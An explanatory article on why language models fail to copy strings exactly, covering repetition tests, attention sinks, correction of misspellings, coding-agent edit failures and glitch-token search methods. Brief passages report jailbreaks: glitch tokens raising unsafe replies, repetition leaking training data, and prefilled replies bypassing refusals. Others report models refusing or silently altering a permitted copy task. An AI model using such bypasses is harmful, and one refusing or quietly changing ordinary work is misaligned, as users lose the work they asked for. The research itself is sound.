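To copy a string, a model has to keep track of its place in the source. Induction heads find that place by matching the most recent tokens, which works only if those tokens occur once in the source. Suppose a model copying *A A A A B A A A* matches the last three tokens it has written. After it writes *A A A*, the source contains three matches, one followed by *A*, one by *B* and one by the end of the string. The model may therefore write *B* too soon, skip it or stop early.

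Jelassi and colleagues found direct evidence of this kind of matching. They trained a small attention model to copy random letters, then tested it on strings in which one sequence occurred twice. Repeats of up to four tokens made little difference to accuracy, but longer ones lowered it. The model seems to have located its position in the string by matching about five tokens.

Random strings rarely cause trouble for such a model. Jelassi and colleagues prove that the chance of a random string containing the same *n*-token sequence twice is below *L*² / *D*^*n*, where *L* is the string's length and *D* is the number of possible tokens. For 300 random letters and sequences of five, the chance is less than 0.8%. In a run of 300 identical letters, every sequence of five is the same.

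The largest published test with such runs comes from Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025). Chroma asked models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen families to reproduce a run of one word with a single odd word somewhere in it, such as "apples" among many copies of "apple". It used seven pairs of words. For each pair, it varied the position of the odd word and used twelve lengths from 25 to 10,000 words, which gave 1,090 prompts. The models ran at temperature 0 with as little reasoning as their settings allowed, and they could write up to twice as many tokens as the prompt contained.

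Every model got worse as the runs grew longer, but the problems began at very different lengths.

| Model | Length of the run | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 words | Wrote too few words |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50–250 words | Tended to repeat the common word up to the output limit |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Above 500 words | Wrote too few words |
| Gemini models | From about 500–750 words | Wrote words that were not in the prompt |
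| Claude Opus 4 | From about 2,500 words | Commented on the text first, and sometimes didn't copy it |
| GPT-4.1 | From about 2,500 words | Sometimes refused |
| Qwen3-8B | From about 5,000 words | Wrote unrelated text, such as a passage about needing a break |

Longer runs weren't always harder, since GPT-4 Turbo did better at 500 words than at 250. Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed the later Claude models up to its output limit of 8,192 tokens. Models most often put the odd word in the right position when it came near the start of the run. This makes sense if a model's count gets less accurate as it writes.

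Chroma scored the replies by normalized Levenshtein distance, which counts the edits needed to turn one text into the other and adjusts for length. This is much more lenient than requiring an exact match. If a model copies a 6,000-character run of 999 "apple"s and one "apples" but drops the *s* in "apples", it has made only one edit and would score about 99.98%, despite missing the one word that differs. Chroma therefore also recorded whether the odd word was present and in the right place.

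The scores leave out cases in which the model didn't attempt the task. These made up 2.89% of Claude Opus 4's replies, 2.55% of GPT-4.1's and 4.21% of Qwen3-8B's. In one case, Opus 4 declined on the grounds that the request might be a test of whether it would reproduce copyrighted text. Chroma dropped GPT-3.5 Turbo because a content filter blocked 60.29% of its replies. In a strict repetition test, all of these replies would count as failures.

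Chroma sells a database for AI applications and benefits if models struggle with long inputs, as The Decoder points out in *Yet another study finds that overloading LLMs with information leads to worse results*. This is a reason to want an independent replication, and others can check the results because Chroma published its code.

### Why repetition disturbs attention

Chroma didn't look for the cause inside the models. One likely cause is that models represent long runs of different lengths almost identically. Suppose a prompt has *n* ones after a single different token, and an attention head gives every position equal weight. The ones then get *n*/(*n* + 1) of the weight, which is 0.900 and 0.909 for runs of 9 and 10, and 0.9900 and 0.9901 for runs of 99 and 100. Many models store numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, whose values are about 0.004 apart in this range. After rounding,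 the weights for 9 and 10 still differ, but those for 99 and 100 are the same.

In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024), Barbero, Banino and colleagues proved that as a sequence grows, its final vector becomes almost identical to that of the same sequence with its last token repeated once more. The proof assumes that information about position fades with distance. In Google's Gemma 7B, the difference between the two vectors was close to the limit of the number format's precision after about 50 repeated digits. When the vectors are this close, the model can't distinguish a string that needs one more word from one that is finished.

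Barbero and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5 on sequences of ones that ended in a single zero. When they asked for the last digit, the model began to answer "one" once the sequence reached about 300 digits. It did better when the zero came first. Information from an early token can reach the end through many later positions, while information from the last token can pass only through that token's own position.

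A hint that the answer wasn't necessarily a one helped considerably, so the model must still have been able to find the zero, at least in those cases. Alternating ones and zeros also helped.

When the prompt asked for a copy, adding a comma after every third digit kept Gemma's internal vectors further apart. This might make a long run of digits easier to copy, but the measurement was of the vectors, not the accuracy of the copies. The user would also have to remove the commas afterwards.

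Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, found another cause. Language models usually give a lot of attention to the first token of a text, which holds attention that isn't needed elsewhere. Researchers call this an attention sink. To create it, the model has to recognise which token is first.

Llama 2 identifies the first token indirectly. The attention heads in its first layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token can attend only to itself, and the result marks it as first. In a long run of one word, the other tokens are identical to the current one, so the result is nearly the same as for a single token. A few neurons in the next layer then add very large values to the repeated tokens, as they normally do only to the first. Later layers give these tokens far too much attention, and the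 model stops repeating the word and generates other text.

The number of repetitions needed to trigger this varied widely:

| Model | Repetitions |
|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 450 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,200 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,000 |

Switching off these neurons removed most of the large values, which is good evidence that the neurons produce them. The researchers also wrote a patch that holds a neuron at its value for an ordinary token. In their published examples, the patched model kept repeating the word instead of switching to other text. The patch changed scores on five general benchmarks by less than two points.

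This can't be the whole explanation for Chroma's results. GPT-4 Turbo had trouble at 50 words, far below every threshold in the table, though nobody outside OpenAI can check its neurons. Some words, such as "dust", failed to produce the effect in Llama 2, and the way the first layer marks the first token seems to be specific to that model. For short runs, a more likely cause of failure is that the model can't match its place in the copy to its place in the original, or can't tell similar lengths apart.

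Endless repetition has also been a security problem, because researchers showed in 2023 that it could make ChatGPT reveal memorised training text. More recently, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b passed 254 of 256 trials with repeated tokens, according to AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities. The trials were run with garak, a program that scans models for weaknesses. It looks for signs that the model has stopped repeating and leaked data, so a pass doesn't mean the model repeated the string the right number of times.

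Wen and colleagues found that newer models still have trouble with repetitive strings. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Chroma's experiment with 2026 models, so we don't know whether they can copy longer runs than earlier models could. We also don't know how many failures come from each cause. To find out, researchers would have to record a model's attention and internal vectors at the step where a copy goes wrong.

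### Correcting what should be copied

When a string contains a mistake, the wording the model expects competes with the wording it was given. Suppose the copying heads give the misspelling "prios" a logit of 6, while the model's knowledge of English gives "priors" a logit of 4. If all other tokens have much lower logits, the model writes the misspelling with a probability of 88%. If the model expected "priors" more strongly and gave it a logit of 8, the probability of a correct copy would fall to 12%, even though the copying heads would work as well as before.

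This could make larger models worse at copying mistakes, and in 2023 there was evidence that it did. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. One winning entry, Resisting Correction, has 7,344 items. Each asks for an exact repetition, gives a few completed examples and then presents a sentence containing something unusual, such as a typing error or a changed word in a famous quotation. The reply is filled in up to that point, and the test compares the probabilities the model gives to the word as written in the prompt and to the corrected word.

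Small models usually chose the original word, while larger ones chose the correction more often. Accuracy fell more steeply with size in two series of models that developers had tuned with human ratings to make them more helpful. People's answers matched the expected ones on every item checked. McKenzie and colleagues also show GPT-4 correcting a misspelling that it should have repeated.

The trend may not continue as models grow. In four model series, accuracy showed signs of recovering at the largest sizes, though DeepMind's Chinchilla was the only one whose largest model beat its smallest. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports a similar recovery on six of the contest's eleven tasks. It also reports that one worked example in the prompt stopped the steady decline on all of them.

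The choice of examples probably matters. The examples in McKenzie and colleagues' sample prompt contain no mistakes, so they fit correcting the text as well as copying it. An example that copies a typing error unchanged would make the task clearer.

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) added typing errors to as many as 16 tokens in each question and found that larger models kept more of their accuracy. To do this, a model has to recover the intended word from the misspelled one. This skill is usually useful, but it can easily lead a model to write the intended word when it should copy the misspelling.

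Models sometimes mention the conflict. In Chroma's test, Claude Opus 4 pointed out the odd word in one run and asked whether to copy the text as written or change "apples" to "apple". In another, it described the odd word as an error and declined to copy the text. A user can deal with such a reply more easily than with a silent correction, which may go unnoticed.

### Failed edits in coding agents

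Coding agents, which are programs that let a language model change software, routinely run into this problem when they edit files. The model often has to quote the old passage and supply the new one, and the editing tool usually rejects the edit if the quotation doesn't exactly match text in the file.

Suppose a file contains a function with the misspelled name "recieve_data". If the model quotes it as "receive_data", the tool finds nothing and reports an error. If the model makes the same correction in the new text, the edit may succeed, but the program can break because other files still use the old spelling.

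*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) lists this kind of failed search among the common problems of two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. It attributes most cases to formatting or small differences in the text. Weaker models had more failed edits than stronger ones such as Claude 4, the opposite of the trend in *Resisting Correction*. But the two tests measure different things, because most code that an agent edits contains no misspellings, so the expected wording usually matches the given wording.

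Counts of failed edits also include errors other than copying mistakes. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) searched the logs of coding agents for failed replacements and gives two typical causes. Either the tool couldn't find the passage because of differences in spacing or formatting, or it found the passage more than once and it was unclear which one to change. In the second case, the model may have quoted the text perfectly. A search can also fail because the file has changed since the model read it.

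Some developers make their tools tolerate inexact copies. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) tries nine ways to match a quoted passage. It starts with an exact search, then ignores spaces at the ends of lines, differences in indentation and the way special characters are written. If the first and last lines match, it can accept a middle section that is only roughly similar. The tool then takes the matching passage from the file, so the model's copying errors don't get into the search text.

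Loose matching makes edits more reliable, but a successful edit no longer proves that the model copied the passage correctly. The tool could also change the wrong part of a file. The tolerated differences suggest which errors developers expect. Most involve spaces, line breaks and indentation, which carry little meaning in ordinary prose but can change how a program runs.

There is much less evidence about how often current models silently correct text they should copy. Resisting Correction covers models up to GPT-4 and gives them only two possible answers, while the logs of coding agents mix several kinds of error. No recent study seems to have compared how often 2026 models exactly copy strings containing mistakes and matching strings without them. Unusual punctuation has been studied even less.

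## How repetition tests are run, scored and used

Published counts of failed repetitions depend heavily on the test. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 20 tokens that Llama 2 7B could hardly produce, while Zhang and colleagues counted 6,425 failures among the 32,000 tokens of the same model's chat version. Both teams used repetition prompts but differed in how they worded them, which tokens they tried and what they counted as a failure, so a failure rate means little without these details.

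### Choosing the strings

A tester studying a particular token needs to check that the prompt contains it. Decoding the token's ID and encoding the resulting text again rules out unreachable tokens, but a token can pass that check and still be missing from the encoded prompt. The tokenizer may merge the token's first character with the quotation mark before it, or use a different token when the text follows a space. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, therefore put « before each token both in this check and in their prompts. To be certain, a tester can encode the finished prompt and look for the intended ID.

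Zhang and colleagues put each token in single quotation marks but don't mention checking that the prompt still contains the intended token, so some of their failures may involve other tokens. They also tested every entry in the vocabulary, including Llama 2's 256 single-byte tokens, half of which can't appear as text on their own. The 256 tokens make up only 0.8% of the vocabulary, so they explain little of the 20% failure rate. Tang and colleagues also test tokens that contain partial characters, and compare the reply with whatever part of the token can be decoded. Land and Bartolo and Wu and colleagues both exclude these tokens.

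The test also needs controls, which are strings the model ought to be able to copy. Ordinary words and random strings of letters and digits show whether the model can follow the request at all. If the suspected tokens are mostly foreign words or symbols, the tester should add well-trained tokens of the same kind. Otherwise, a general weakness with Polish or punctuation will look like a fault in particular tokens. An example from Li and colleagues shows why controls matter. When they asked text-davinci-003 to repeat "Assuming", it replied "You are asking me to repeat the string". "Assuming" is a common English word, so the model probably misread the request.

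### Wording the request

Testing a string with several prompts helps to show whether the token or the wording causes a failure. Tang and colleagues use four kinds of repetition prompt when they choose replacements for glitch tokens. The model has to repeat the string directly, extract it from a sentence, return it after the prompt has labelled it "A", or pick it from a list. If a string fails with all four, the wording is probably not the cause.

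Failures caused by the prompt's wording matter most when a tester tries a whole vocabulary. Suppose that 0.4% of Llama 3's 128,256 tokens are badly under-trained, that the test catches all 513 of them, and that the model also fails on 2% of the other tokens because of the wording. The test then gives about 3,070 failures, and 83% of them are false alarms. If the tester adds a second wording and counts only the tokens that fail under both, about 51 false alarms remain, or 9% of the failures counted. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the two wordings cause failures on unrelated tokens. A model that translates a French word under one wording, instead of repeating it, will probably translate it under the other.

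Wu and colleagues count a token as a glitch token only if it fails their own prompt and two more adapted from earlier studies. Li and colleagues instead count a token if it fails any one of three tasks, so each extra task can only lengthen their list.

### Decoding, reasoning and tools

Greedy decoding is the best starting point because it keeps chance out of the choice of tokens. Tang and colleagues also fixed the number format and the random seed, which should give the same results each time on the same system. Li and colleagues did five runs at temperature 0, which show whether the software is stable but aren't five independent trials.

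To estimate how often users would see a failure, a tester should also draw samples at the temperature that users get. If the model copies a string correctly in all of *n* independent samples, the highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model copies a string correctly in every sample, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 45% for five samples, 14% for 20 and 3% for 100. Five correct copies are therefore weak evidence that a string is safe to use.

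Limiting reply length can also hide information. Without a limit, Li and colleagues got an average of 199 tokens in reply to glitch tokens and 59 in reply to normal ones. Tang and colleagues cut replies off after 64 tokens. That is enough to copy a single token, but a reply stuck in a loop then looks like any other wrong answer unless the tester records why it ended.

Tang and colleagues switched off the Qwen models' thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. With this mode on, a model could spell out the string, compare its draft with the prompt and fix mistakes, so the test would measure checking as well as copying. Results with thinking on and off are both useful, but testers should keep them separate.

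Tools change the task further. If a program reads the string from a file and prints it, the copy is exact no matter how badly the model handles the string. If the model has to type the string into the program first, it can make its usual copying mistakes there. A tester who leaves tools on should therefore save the code along with the reply.

### Scoring the reply

Tang and colleagues count a repetition as correct only if it matches the original string byte for byte. The scoring program must first find the copy in the reply, because chat models often add words such as "Sure, the string is". Comparing the whole reply with the string would reject correct copies that come with these extra words, but if the program accepts the string anywhere in the reply, a model can pass by quoting it while declining to repeat it.

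Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by writing the start of the reply themselves, up to the opening «, and checking only what the model writes next. Li and colleagues begin the reply with "Of course! Here is the repeated string:", partly to get past safety refusals. Writing the start of the reply makes scoring easier, but it suppresses some of the refusals and evasions that an ordinary user would see. It also works only where the tester can control how the reply begins.

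A good compromise is to save the raw reply and score it twice, once byte for byte and once after removing spaces and quotation marks around the copy. The difference between the two scores shows how many failures are due only to formatting. Refusals, filter stops, empty replies and replies that hit the length limit each need a separate count. Whether they are failures depends on the purpose of the test. To someone who needs the string back, a refusal is as bad as a wrong word, but it doesn't show how well the model learned the token.

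### Three tasks or one

Tang and colleagues take their three tasks (repetition, spelling and length) from GlitchQuiz, a set of tests that several of the same researchers introduced in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (2026). GlitchQuiz keeps Li and colleagues' tasks but varies the wording more. In an appendix to *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues also count the tokens under narrower definitions, which shows how much each task adds. The percentages in the first three columns are shares of the whole vocabulary.

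| Model | Fails repetition | Fails repetition or spelling | Fails any of the three | Share of the three-task list that fails only length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11,733 (9.1%) | 12.9% | 17.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10,049 (7.8%) | 10.5% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21,740 (8.3%) | 11.3% | 13.8% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 23,464 (9.0%) | 13.4% | 18.4% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16,884 (6.8%) | 9.5% | 11.9% | 19.5% |
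| Qwen3.6-27B | 17,377 (7.0%) | 9.9% | 12.5% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 18,444 (7.4%) | 10.9% | 14.2% | 23.0% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 3,058 (9.6%) | 13.8% | 19.5% | 29.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 12,204 (7.9%) | 11.0% | 13.2% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 11,126 (8.6%) | 12.4% | 15.8% | 21.8% |

Adding spelling and length tasks to the repetition test roughly doubles the failure rate in most models and changes how the models rank. For example, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has the third-lowest failure rate on repetition alone but the sixth-lowest on all three tasks together.

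The length task is the hardest to justify as a test of individual tokens, because language models are known to count characters poorly. Tang and colleagues reply that the models counted correctly for at least 80–88% of each vocabulary, so the failures mostly depend on the token. But a model can fail on a token simply because it is long, and ruling this out would require comparing tokens with the same number of characters.

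The broader list may still be useful for safety testing. Following the GlitchQuiz paper, Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and the models gave unsafe replies to 23.4% of them. When GlitchPatch gave the models the same text in different tokens, the rate fell to 6.1%, so the original tokens must have caused most of the unsafe replies. Another language model judged which replies were unsafe, and it agreed with human judges 93% of the time.

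### Why the counts differ so much

The number of tasks explains only part of the largest gaps between counts. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B, or 0.4% of the vocabulary. Tang and colleagues' three tasks flag 22,026 in Llama-3.1-8B, 40 times as many. Without the spelling and length tasks, their count falls to 11,733, still 21 times as many, so most of the gap remains even when both counts come from repetition tests alone.

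The table compares three kinds of test on older models. Numbers marked "about" are estimated totals, calculated by dividing the number of tokens a search found by the share of the total that number represents.

| Model | Probability never reaches 1% | Fails any of three tasks, after worked examples | Fails one plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20 | about 2,300 | 6,425 |
| Mistral 7B | 53 | about 1,020 | about 2,780 |
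| Gemma 2B | 3,161 | not tested | about 27,960 |

(The versions of each model differ slightly between columns.)

**Threshold.** The first column gives Land and Bartolo's counts. A token with a 30% probability passes their 1% threshold, but it fails an exact-match test if a wrong token has a 50% probability.

**Prompts.** The middle column comes from Li and colleagues and the last from Zhang and colleagues. A token could fail Li and colleagues' test in three ways and Zhang and colleagues' in only one, yet the first test produced far fewer failures. The most likely reason is that Li and colleagues showed the model three completed examples and wrote the start of its answer, while Zhang and colleagues only asked it to repeat the token. Land and Bartolo's prompts give the model even more help, since one shows it 19 copies of the token before asking for another.

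Li and colleagues' totals are uncertain. As a baseline, they picked half of the vocabulary at random, which should catch about half of the glitch tokens. They report that it caught only 39% in Llama 2. Doubling the number of glitch tokens in the random half gives a total of about 1,800 instead of 2,300. Both figures are far below 6,425.

Land and Bartolo tested only the 639 most suspicious tokens in Llama 2, so they couldn't have found thousands of failures. Testing the others would probably have added few, because 619 of the 639 passed and the untested tokens looked better trained. The full check of OLMo also added few failures.

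Land and Bartolo designed their prompts to work with base models, which aren't trained as assistants, but the 6,425 failures come from a chat model. A chat model may add a comment, correct the string or ask what the user means, and a strict test counts all of these as failures. No one has run both tests on the same version of Llama 2, so we can't say how much this difference affects the results.

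Similar tests give similar results. Using plain requests, Zhang and colleagues found about 2,780 failures in the first version of Mistral-7B-Instruct, and Tang and colleagues found 3,058 in the second version. Because the teams worked separately, a rate of around 9% for this kind of test seems fairly reliable.

Broad definitions also change which tokens are counted as glitch tokens. Li and colleagues measured how often glitch tokens occur in ShareGPT-90k, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4's glitch tokens made up 2.6% of the text, and Vicuna-13b's made up 3.9%. Tokens that were rare in training would be very unlikely to make up so much of ordinary conversations, so many of the listed tokens must be common ones that the models misspell, miscount or copy badly when those tokens appear alone.

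### Searching without testing every token

Testing a whole vocabulary is slow. Li and colleagues needed about six hours per model on average, and Zhang and colleagues, who tested models with larger vocabularies, needed about 27. Both teams, and later Wu and colleagues, looked for ways to test only the tokens most likely to fail.

GlitchHunter, the method of Li and colleagues, relies on the observation that glitch tokens tend to have similar vectors. It works in rounds:

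1. Link each token to the 50 tokens with the nearest vectors.
2. Give each link a weight, so that closer neighbours count for more.
3. Split this network into clusters with an existing method, the Leiden algorithm, which looks for groups with strong links inside them.
4. Test 5% of the tokens in each cluster, and drop the clusters in which no tested token fails.
5. Build a new network from the remaining tokens and start again. Stop when a round removes nothing.

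The weight of the link from token *i* to its neighbour *j* is:

*W*(*i*, *j*) = exp(−max(0, *d*(*i*, *j*) − *ρ*(*i*)) / *σ*(*i*))

Here *d* is the distance between the two vectors and *ρ*(*i*) is the distance from token *i* to its nearest neighbour, so the nearest neighbour gets a weight of 1. The scale *σ*(*i*) varies by token so that each token's weights add up to log₂ 50, or about 5.6. Without this adjustment, tokens in sparse regions would have only very weak links.

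Across eight models, 99.4% of the tokens that GlitchHunter reported were glitch tokens by Li and colleagues' definition, and it found 63.2% of all such tokens. Li and colleagues give an average running time of 72 minutes 41 seconds, but the times for the individual models average ten minutes more. The search still took about 77% less time than a full sweep.

Zhang and colleagues later tested GlitchHunter on five models, and it found only 26.5% of the tokens they counted as glitch tokens. Much of the drop from its original results comes from their different definition of a glitch token. In Llama 2, GlitchHunter found 1,955 glitch tokens in their test, compared with about 1,494 in the original one, but its share fell from 65% to 30% because the total number of glitch tokens had nearly tripled. It did worst on Qwen and Gemma, which have much larger vocabularies, finding less than 15% of the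 glitch tokens in each. Zhang and colleagues' own method, GlitchProber, found 64.5% across the five models and took about an hour and a half per model, compared with almost eight hours for GlitchHunter.

GlitchMiner, the method of Wu and colleagues, looks for tokens that make the model uncertain about what to write. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

*H*(*t*) = −Σ *P*(*v* | *t*) log *P*(*v* | *t*)

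The sum runs over every token *v* that the model could write next when the prompt asks it to repeat *t*. In the earlier toy example, the model gave "cat" a probability above 99.99% when it had to repeat *cat*, so the entropy was almost zero. For the under-trained *X*, the probabilities were 0.44, 0.39 and 0.17, and the entropy was 1.03, out of a maximum of 1.10 for three tokens.

Calculating the entropy for every token would take as long as testing them all. GlitchMiner therefore starts from one token, *t*₀, and estimates the entropy of the 32 tokens with the nearest vectors:

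*H*(*t*) ≈ *H*(*t*₀) + ∇*H*(*t*₀) · (*e*(*t*) − *e*(*t*₀))

Here *e* is a token's input vector, and the gradient ∇*H* describes how the entropy changes as the vector moves. Suppose *H*(*t*₀) is 2, the gradient is (0.5, −1), and a neighbour's vector differs from that of *t*₀ by (0.2, −0.3). The estimate for the neighbour is 2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 2.4. This assumes the entropy changes linearly, which is reasonable only over short distances, so the method considers only close neighbours. It then computes the true entropy of the eight neighbours with the highest estimates, moves to the one with the highest true entropy, and repeats.

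Across ten models, GlitchMiner found an average of 612 glitch tokens among the first 1,000 tokens it tested and 980 among the first 2,000. The second thousand yielded only 368, so the search gets less productive as it continues. Wu and colleagues report that these results are 10.5% and 10.7% better than those of the best earlier method. They compare methods by how many glitch tokens each finds in a fixed number of tests, so the figures don't show what share of a model's glitch tokens GlitchMiner would eventually find.

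High entropy is also an imperfect sign of failure. When ChatGPT consistently repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute", it may have assigned the wrong word a very high probability. A token like that would have low entropy, so GlitchMiner would tend to test it late, even though its repetition check would catch the error. The method should work best for tokens where the model spreads probability across several candidates.

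These shortcut searches all need access to the model's vectors, internal values or gradients, which usually means open weights. With open weights, though, a full sweep takes only computing time, and Tang and colleagues ran all three tasks on vocabularies of up to 262,144 tokens. The shortcuts would save the most money on closed models that charge per request, but outsiders can't use them there.

### What failed copies reveal about closed models

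For closed models, testers can find strings to test by looking at an open model with a related tokenizer. Land and Bartolo did this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose tokenizer several open models had reused or extended. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of the strings that were badly under-trained in those open models, such as "useRalative" and " ForCanBeConverted". Some models wrote a different string and then couldn't tell it apart from the original, while others began repeating themselves.

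Land and Bartolo framed the request as a programming task. Their prompt asked the model to put each item of a Python list called "passwords" on a separate line, and warned that the application would break if any value changed. Some items began with a label such as "Mistral:", partly because models often drop a space right after a quotation mark, even with normal tokens. They found that this format gave fewer false alarms than other prompts.

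Repetition failures can also show which models are related. When Land and Bartolo tested two of Mistral's hosted models, the "medium" model failed on strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, while the "large" model failed on strings typical of Mistral's own smaller models. An early version of "medium", leaked under the name "miqu", had already suggested that the model might derive from Llama 2 70B. The repetition results fit that explanation, but the published example uses only three strings from each family, so it would be weak evidence without the leak.

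Anthropic's software kit for developers included a tokenizer for Claude 2. Land and Bartolo searched it for long tokens that are part of even longer ones, since BPE often leaves such fragments unused. One was "CandidateFaciNum", which is part of "iCandidateFaciNum". Some of these strings confused Claude 2.1, but none had any effect on the Claude 3 models.

Claude 3's correct copies are consistent with a new tokenizer, and comments in the kit support that explanation by noting that the old tokenizer was inaccurate for Claude 3. The copies alone would be much weaker evidence, because Claude 3 could also have copied the strings correctly if Anthropic had kept the old tokenizer and trained the model on text that contained them.

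A failure is usually more informative than a success. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a closed model uses a certain tokenizer. In models with that tokenizer a particular string fails 80% of the time, and in other models 2% of the time. If the string fails, the chance rises to:

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 91%

If the model copies the string correctly, the chance that it uses the suspected tokenizer falls to about 5%. These numbers are invented. Real ones are hard to get because a newer model may have learned tokens that its predecessors hadn't, which would make a correct copy much weaker evidence against that tokenizer. Strings from the same source also tend to fail together, so ten failures aren't ten independent pieces of evidence.

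Even closely related models fail on different tokens. Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which use the same tokenizer, shared 1,827 glitch tokens, an overlap of 65%. The overlap was only 34% between the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2, which have the same tokenizer and developer. Llama 2 13B overlapped more (42%) with Vicuna-13b, a model of the same size that another team had fine-tuned from a Llama model. We should therefore expect related models to match only partially, and a mismatch on a few strings doesn't rule out a relationship.

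The same approach could help identify a model that a company offers under a code name, much as one Twitter user linked OpenAI's models through their replies to " SolidGoldMagikarp". Two models giving the same wrong word is stronger evidence of a link than both failing to repeat the string, because unrelated models could both fail on a rare string but would be unlikely to replace it with the same word. The tester would still have to rule out filters, hidden system prompts and services that pass some requests to a different model, since each can change the reply.

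### False alarms and missed tokens

A dropped leading space is the simplest false alarm. The model may have read and copied the word correctly but started its reply without the space, as people normally do. Exact scoring counts this as a failure, and many entries in a typical vocabulary begin with a space. If models always dropped it, failure rates would be far above the 7–10% that Tang and colleagues report for repetition, so either the models usually kept the space or the scoring allowed for its absence. Putting a label or another word before the string, as Land and Bartolo did, is a better solution because text normally has a space at that point.

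Failures are harder to interpret when the model translates a string instead of repeating it. Li and colleagues report that Vicuna-13b replied to "Longrightarrow" with "consequently". "Longrightarrow" is a typesetting command for the arrow that means "implies", so the model had apparently understood the token. A tester can check for this by asking the model to repeat common words or similar commands. If it translates those too, the problem comes from the model's tendency to translate, not from a fault in the token. Land and Bartolo note that the model's weights can be a better guide than its replies in such cases.

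Their own test mostly errs in the other direction, by passing tokens that still cause errors in ordinary prompts. This suits their purpose of finding the most clearly undertrained tokens. A company that wants to know which product codes its chatbot will garble needs a stricter test, with prompts like those its customers write.

In one study, most of the tokens that a broad test had flagged as glitch tokens also gave models trouble in practical tasks. Tang and colleagues put tokens from the three-task list into questions, sentences to copy and unfinished names in code, and the models failed at least one of these tasks for 70.7% of the tokens. They give no matching figure for normal tokens, so some of the 70.7% may reflect tasks that the models find hard with any token.
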